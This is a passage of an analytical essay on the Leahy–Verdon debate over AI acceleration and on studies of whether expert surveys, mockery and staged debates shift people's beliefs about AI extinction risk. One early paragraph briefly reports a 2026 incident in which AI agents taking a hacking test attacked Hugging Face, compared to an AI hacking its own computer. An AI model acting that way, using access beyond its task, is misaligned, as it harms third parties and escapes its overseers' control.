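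Leahy and Verdon could have argued about whether faster progress makes new inventions safer. Faster progress shortens the time between risky inventions but doesn't add any on the way to a particular one. That is bad if people would use the time to prepare, and makes little difference if they would waste it. Verdon might add that growth pays for research that makes the next invention safer. Leahy would need to explain what people would do with a pause, and Verdon why safety research would keep up without one.

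When Leahy said that people had to improve their policies and institutions, Verdon agreed but thought it was "far too early". Leahy asked when the right time would be and how anyone would know, then shouted that Verdon had no plan.

The question was good but badly asked. Waiting is a reasonable policy if you can say what you are waiting for. One viewer who sided with Verdon on this said people would probably need to slow down if an AI trained to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft hacked its own computer instead. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face differs somewhat from that example, since OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test. But it is close enough that anyone who said "too early" in 2024 should now explain whether it is still too early.

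### Verdon's question about power

The longest part of the debate, about 36 minutes, dealt with institutions and regulation, and Leahy had more to explain there. Verdon warned against too many laws and against central control. Somebody would have to decide which AI systems people may build, inspect computers to make sure people obey, and punish those who don't. Verdon wanted to know who would have this power and what would limit it.

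Verdon's later interview on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, opens with a clip that gives one reason for his worry. The argument uses computer science's distinction between exploration and exploitation. A person who always eats at the best restaurant she knows is exploiting her knowledge, but she will never find a better one unless she explores by trying new places. In a free market, the argument goes, many people explore different ideas at once, and a central authority that makes everyone follow its plan will "kill exploration".

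This is a strong argument against letting one office plan the economy. It works because most failed experiments hurt only the people who chose to take part, or at least don't hurt everyone. If a hundred companies try new ideas and 95 go bankrupt, the other five may still leave society better off. The argument fails for an experiment that could ruin all hundred companies and their customers. A society could forbid a few experiments like that and still allow nearly all others, although somebody would have to decide which ones to forbid.

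Leahy agreed with much of Verdon's criticism, which made his own position harder to defend. "I just don't trust our institutions," he said, and he thought civilisation was currently "not able to handle powerful technology". Yet he wanted institutions to restrict AI. He argued that people could build better institutions but needed time to do it.

That answer is consistent, but it doesn't cover the period before the better institutions exist. Leahy had proposed to Hotz a temporary limit on computing power, which governments he doesn't trust would have to impose and might decide not to lift. A law could limit this danger by expiring after a few years unless a parliament renewed it, and by letting courts and outside experts examine the regulator's decisions. But big companies could still influence the regulator, as Verdon feared, and other countries might keep building. Verdon had also raised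 global competition, but he and Leahy spent only about three minutes on it.

Leahy's argument about dice also applies to his own remedy. A government that controls all the most powerful AI might become a tyranny that nobody could remove, and every new institution with that much power is another roll of the dice. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how dangerous AI is, and Leahy and Verdon had said little about that.

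Verdon spoke of keeping a balance of power in society, but his position had the same gap as Howard's, because doing without a regulator wouldn't by itself spread power evenly. Keeping that balance may require laws, such as those the government uses to break up monopolies.

Verdon also argued that people should be free to build things or to live in the woods without technology. Leahy compared libertarians to house cats, which depend completely on a system they don't understand or appreciate. The joke doesn't answer Verdon's question about power. A better reply would have been that moving to the woods offers no protection from an AI that kills everyone.

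### What viewers made of it

One blogger, who had criticised e/acc before, took detailed notes on the whole debate and thought it was good and fair. He praised the moderator for mostly staying out of it and thought many of Verdon's questions had no good answers. His main complaint was that Verdon kept moving from sensible claims about the value of growth to extreme ones that didn't follow from them, then returning to the sensible ones when Leahy attacked. He said that a reasonable Verdon and a less careful one both took part in the debate, while an abusive one appeared only on Twitter.

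Another reviewer, who leaned slightly towards e/acc, called the first hour "insufferable" and blamed Leahy more than Verdon. He had hoped for new arguments against developing AI at full speed, but thought Leahy gave only one direct argument, two hours and 40 minutes in. He accused Leahy of bad faith for pushing Verdon's values to absurd extremes. The debate didn't change his opinion about the danger from AI.

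The replies to that review were split. One reader said that Leahy was right about everything and that the vacuum and the dice had been the real subject all along. Leahy had said in the debate that AI was only the most pressing example and that "the main thing I care about is technology in general". Another reader, who also wanted Leahy's side to do well, thought that Verdon's arguments were bad but that he had won anyway because he was the better performer.

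The reviewer who accused Leahy of bad faith was too harsh about the vacuum question, but right about what was missing. Leahy showed that people shouldn't build something that will probably kill everyone, but Verdon could accept that without accepting that AI is such a thing. In MLST's chapter list, "AI discussion" takes up five minutes and existential risks nine, out of more than two and a half hours. AI came up elsewhere, but Leahy never went through the claims about capability, goals, power and correction in a way that Verdon would have had to answer.

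Verdon is partly to blame because his slow answers used up the time. After the first 15 minutes, a moderator could have helped both of them by pointing out that Verdon had accepted the principle of a ban and asking Leahy why AI deserved one.

### Did Leahy call for violence?

Both men said they had enjoyed the discussion, but Verdon later accused Leahy on Twitter of grandstanding and invited Eliezer Yudkowsky to debate him instead. He then claimed that Leahy had called for violence.

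The claim was about a moment when Leahy was arguing that society has to limit competition. Using a thought experiment about a shot to the head, he said that two rivals may compete by making better products but not by killing each other, and that this rule holds because the state will use force against anyone who breaks it. Political thinkers call this the state's monopoly on violence, an ordinary idea in politics.

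Leahy used shooting Verdon as an example of something society rightly forbids. In context, he wasn't threatening Verdon or asking anyone else to hurt him. Verdon objected to the wording at the time but didn't seem alarmed. The example was still a mistake, because it is rude to imagine shooting the person you are talking to, and Leahy could have made the same point with an example about car theft. Even a viewer who otherwise agreed with him was embarrassed by it.

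The issue went beyond manners, because if people come to think that those who warn about AI doom support violence, they have a reason to ignore the warnings without considering them. The blogger who had praised the debate went through the passage, rejected Verdon's claim, and decided not to write about him at such length again.

### A map of the argument

MLST says that the Society Library, which collects the arguments on disputed questions, mapped the debate, producing a less hostile record of it.

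An argument map is a diagram that shows each claim separately and links it to those that support or oppose it. In *Jamie Joyce on The Society Library*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show, Joyce explains that the organisation she runs links arguments and claims so that they support larger propositions. It doesn't matter in what order or how loudly people spoke.

Leahy's case against open-source AI is easy to draw this way. The conclusion, that nobody should publish the most advanced AI, would go at the top. Below it would go two claims that must both hold: nobody should publish a technology that could kill everyone, and advanced AI could do so. The fighter jet and the vacuum would go under the first claim. The drawing would show that Leahy gave little support for the second. Verdon's worry about central control would be an objection to the conclusion itself, because secrecy might be more dangerous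 than publication even if both claims were true.

An argument map can't show how strong each argument is. Twelve weak objections take up more room than one good one, and readers still have to judge them. Maps also may not make opponents like each other, but Joyce argues in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work* that critics are wrong to judge them by whether they can turn two angry people on Twitter into co-authors. Her organisation took its motto, about inquiry "without fondness for dispute or desire of victory", from Benjamin Franklin's debating club. Calling a video a showdown seems at odds with that motto.

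### Where they went next

Leahy led Conjecture until 2026, according to the Modern CTO Podcast, and is now US director of ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. His complaints have also broadened. On the podcast The Great Simplification he talked about "algorithmic cancer", his name for AI-generated material that crowds out human work because recommendation algorithms can't tell the two apart. The Modern CTO Podcast opens with him saying that none of his friends has children, in a discussion of technology's harms. This fits what he told Verdon about caring most about technology in general. But people can notice and correct low birth rates and bad recommendations, so these problems don't add much to his case about extinction.

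Verdon has kept arguing against central control. In December 2024 Reason, a libertarian magazine, interviewed him under a headline about whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI". The Second Amendment protects Americans' right to own weapons, so the comparison suggests that citizens should have their own AI as a defence against the powerful. It also leads back to Leahy's first question, because Americans may own rifles but not nuclear bombs, and somebody has to decide which a very capable AI resembles.

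The chapter list for Hsu's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* includes long sections on power, the physics behind e/acc and whether to pause AI. Hsu recorded the interview for a documentary, *Machine God*, which he tells Verdon has become rather "doomer-ish".

In 2026 Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin is in one respect a harder opponent for Verdon than Leahy, because he likes technology and distrusts powerful governments and companies, as Verdon does, but takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously. Since 2023 he has argued for speeding up defensive technologies, such as better vaccines and more secure software, ahead of those that help attackers. Verdon can't answer him just by warning about central control. He has to explain why people should accelerate everything, including technologies that make attacks easier.

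## Do expertise, ridicule and staged debate lead viewers to better beliefs?

One reviewer of the debate between Leahy and Verdon said it hadn't changed his opinion of the danger from AI. That seems to be the usual result. When researchers have asked people for their opinions before and after hearing arguments about AI risk, most people's opinions have changed little. Nobody can yet tell whether the opinions that do change become more accurate, because the right answer isn't known.

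The relevant studies used surveys, essays, audio recordings, a lecture and a public debate. None tested a video by Kilcher or MLST, so any claim about how their videos affect viewers' beliefs is a guess based on similar cases.

### What AI researchers say about extinction

A viewer who can't follow the technical arguments might sensibly ask what most experts think. In the largest survey, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the probability of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

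The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Still, about 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A video therefore misrepresents the field if it treats fear of extinction as eccentric or claims that most experts expect extinction.

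The people who answered may not be typical. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and only about one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says many of them "are asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would outperform people at every task before judging the danger. If other sceptics also declined, the results exaggerate the field's fears. There is probably also a bias in the other direction, because people who think AI might kill everyone are less likely to choose a career building it.

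People who work on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 of those invited to a meeting on the subject gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They know the arguments better than most AI researchers do, but many of them chose the work because they were already worried.

Statements by individuals are even harder to interpret. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from people who have worked at the leading laboratories. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these figures makes no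 sense because they have different deadlines and conditions.

Catastrophe is also easy to confuse with extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts consulted in late 2025. They thought that if people carried on as usual, 18 of 24 risks from AI each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. That sounds far worse than the AI Impacts result, but a financial loss of $100 billion, less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina, was enough to count as a catastrophe.

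### Do worried experts know more?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked at whether what experts had read could explain their disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 (about 10%) responded.

Many of them knew little about the case for AI doom. Instrumental convergence is the idea behind the power claim, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard the name. Another 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which is a different and more striking claim.)

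Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity was associated with about 5% of the variation in opinion. Some other differences look larger. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

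Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. That may be true, but the survey can't rule out the reverse, that people learn the terms because they are worried. About one in ten respondents were safety researchers, who knew the terms and strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated. This group alone could produce most of a correlation this small, even if knowing the terms made no difference to anyone else. The safety researchers also knew less than the other respondents about some of the harder ideas in ordinary machine learning.

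In Field's survey, about 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. This overlap may be the survey's most useful result, though Field doesn't dwell on it. Someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want somebody to work on it, but a show that stages a debate between one believer and one sceptic leaves out that view.

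### Does building models help people forecast them?

Expertise is most trustworthy when experts find out quickly whether they were right. A programmer who misunderstands how a benchmark works can run it again the same afternoon, but nobody gets that kind of practice at predicting how governments will respond to a dangerous AI system in 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that even on technical progress, experts have no track record of predicting AGI in particular.

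Their forecasts also depend heavily on the wording of the question. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to outperform people at every task, the researchers' answers implied an even chance by 2047, but the date was 2116 when it asked about machines being able to do every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart.

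The 2047 date had been 2060 in the previous year's survey. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and one product shouldn't move a well-founded forecast by 13 years. Forecasters without a background in AI have done badly too. Kestin and Soares note that AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted in 2021.

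These mistakes were underestimates, like the failed predictions by several of MLST's guests, but experts haven't always erred in that direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also describes a pattern of forecasters putting AGI about 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they are asked. The evidence is a limited set of old predictions, but the 2023 answer of 24 years fits the pattern.

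Someone who has repeatedly underestimated AI should probably give the capability claim a higher probability, but that record provides little evidence about the claims on goals, power and correction.

Technical skill doesn't produce agreement either. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more doubtful than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may have seen more of the newest systems, but they also work for businesses whose value depends on AI becoming very powerful. A viewer can't judge which of these factors matters more by how well a guest explains a neural network.

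### Does mockery change minds?

Kilcher's parody of people who talk about mesa-optimisers was one sentence long, and nobody seems to have measured its effect. The most similar experiments are about conspiracy theories.

*Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (Orosz, Krekó and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with 813 Hungarians recruited through an internet panel. Participants heard a four-and-a-half-minute recording that claimed, among other things, that Jews secretly control the world and that bankers exploit Hungary. They then heard one of four other recordings, chosen at random. One rebutted the theory with facts and figures, one ridiculed people who believe it, one asked for sympathy with the people it blames, and one was a weather forecast. The analysis covers the 709 people who listened to the end.

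Both the rebuttal and the ridicule reduced belief, but only by about three points on a scale spanning 80 points. The appeal to sympathy had no clear effect. People who heard the rebuttal also ended up believing less than those who heard the weather forecast. The same comparison for ridicule fell just short of statistical significance, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time.

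Even this small effect may not be due to the mockery, because nobody heard mockery without argument. The ridiculing speech attacked the same logical flaws as the rebuttal, then made fun of the people who missed them and mentioned believers in lizard men.

The experiment also offers a little evidence on whether it helps to sound like an expert. Listeners' ratings of the speaker were related to how much they believed in the conspiracy overall, but not to how much their belief changed. These detailed results don't support the abstract's claim that the speaker's perceived intelligence and competence contributed to the fall in belief.

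*‘I think youtube’s turning me into a flat earther’*, a study of former conspiracy believers, concludes that mockery is ineffective and may make believers defensive. Former believers are well placed to describe what failed to persuade them at the time, but they can't say how many onlookers heard the jokes and never became believers.

Warning people about persuasion tactics may work better. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a review of earlier experiments, includes three comparisons in which such warnings reduced belief by 0.3 to 0.56 standard deviations. On the Hungarian scale that would be roughly 8 to 15 points. A host could similarly explain before a debate how speakers dodge a question or swap an extreme claim for a modest one.

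This evidence doesn't make a good case for ridiculing AI doom. The experiments count a fall in belief as a success because the conspiracy theory is false. Orosz and colleagues think ridicule works by making listeners want to distance themselves from believers. If so, it should work just as well against a true belief. For example, many doctors once scoffed at the correct idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers.

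Many experts also take AI doom seriously, whereas no body of experts thinks that bankers secretly run the world. Half of the AI researchers in the largest survey gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 5% chance. If a viewer laughs along with Kilcher and lowers her P(doom) from 5% to 1%, she hasn't corrected any mistake she could name. She would need to know which of the claims about capability, goals, power and correction the joke had made less likely.

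### Who won the Munk Debate?

The Munk Debates poll the audience before and after each debate, and the side that gains support wins. In June 2023, 67% agreed at the start that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing against the motion, so LeCun and Mitchell won, though about 64% still agreed with Bengio and Tegmark.

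A swing of three points is weak evidence that anyone was persuaded. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked people to vote by email, and the number who did is unknown. Suppose that 1,000 people had voted at the start and none of them changed their minds. If half of the 330 opponents answered the email, but only 44% of the 670 supporters did, the new result would be

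295 / (295 + 165) = 64%.

The scoring also favours whichever side starts with fewer votes. Suppose everyone voted both times and 9% of each side switched for no good reason, perhaps because they had misread the motion. The motion's supporters would lose six of their 67 percentage points, gain three from the other side, and again finish on 64%.

In that example 9% of the audience changed sides, although the swing is only three points. Munk Debates (2023) confused the two when it announced, six days after the event, that "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their opinions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* similarly thought that the audience largely hadn't changed their minds, although 92% had said they were open to it. The published swing can't show that few people changed their minds, because a tenth of the audience could have moved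 each way without changing the totals.

Even a perfect vote count would measure how persuasive the debaters were, not whether they were right. The audience had bought tickets to a debate about AI, and most already agreed with the motion. The motion was also vague, because someone who puts the risk at 1% could honestly vote either way.

Viewers can also get the facts wrong. One viewer watched the debate closely enough to tabulate the speakers' positions in the LessWrong post, but gave Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10% to 50%. Bengio wrote in the comments that this was the probability of superhuman AI. He had got it from a show of hands at a workshop where most of the researchers knew little or nothing about AI safety.

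Another commenter preferred LeCun and Mitchell's arguments but moved towards Bengio's view, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell had only made points the commenter already knew and agreed with. That is a sensible way to respond to a debate, and it means the same debate can push two reasonable people in opposite directions, depending on what each had heard before.

### An evening at Harvard

Newcomers changed their views most when Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard in March 2026. He summarised the book's argument for about 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes before the audience asked their own questions.

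Kestin and Soares asked the audience, before and after, for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

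The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, so moving from the 40–60% range to the next one raised the reported median by 20 points.

There was no control group, and the speaker was one of the study's two authors. Some people may have raised their answers because of the arguments, and others because they had just spent an hour in a room full of people who took the danger seriously. (The audience was an unusual one. Before Soares said a word, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll.)

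Confidence rose most among people who had known little about the subject. They had spent about an hour with one guest, which is hardly long enough to learn what the best-informed people on the other side would say. An hour with a persuasive sceptic on MLST might well make such viewers surer of the opposite view.

A randomised experiment would deal with some of these problems, and Field's survey included a small one. Each expert read one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay predicts very rapid progress in AI. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't discuss extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Like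 the Harvard survey, it didn't check whether any change lasted.

If newcomers are the easiest to persuade, it matters who reaches them first, and money helps in reaching them. Nvidia, which profits from AI, and Apollo Research, which studies its dangers, have both reached viewers through MLST. A large audience is therefore not evidence that either Soares or Kilcher is right.

### What happens when the two sides talk for longer?

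A ninety-minute staged debate may be too short. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a slower approach, bringing together 22 people who disagreed about AI to examine each other's reasons. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried participants, all specialists in relevant subjects, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

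The participants had no audience to impress and far more information than a viewer gets from a debate, but they hardly converged. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that they weren't disagreeing because one side lacked information or hadn't heard the other's views. If that had been the reason, the exchange would have changed their views more.

The distance between them is greater than it looks. For a sceptic to go from 0.12% to 20%, she would need evidence that is about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't:

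(0.20 / 0.80) ÷ (0.0012 / 0.9988) = 208.

Evidence that is only twice as likely in the first world would take her from 0.12% to 0.24%. She would need eight independent pieces of such evidence to reach the worried group's figure. A debate usually can't supply that many, because the speakers mostly exchange arguments and present very little new evidence.

The stalemate doesn't show which group is right, or that a figure between their estimates is right, but the exchange did help explain their disagreement. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) recounts a conversation with Ezra Karger, who worked on the project. Its main point is that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Part of their disagreement with the worried group is therefore about how soon it might happen. A host who asks two guests for their P(doom)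 without specifying a time period could miss this, even in a 90-minute debate.
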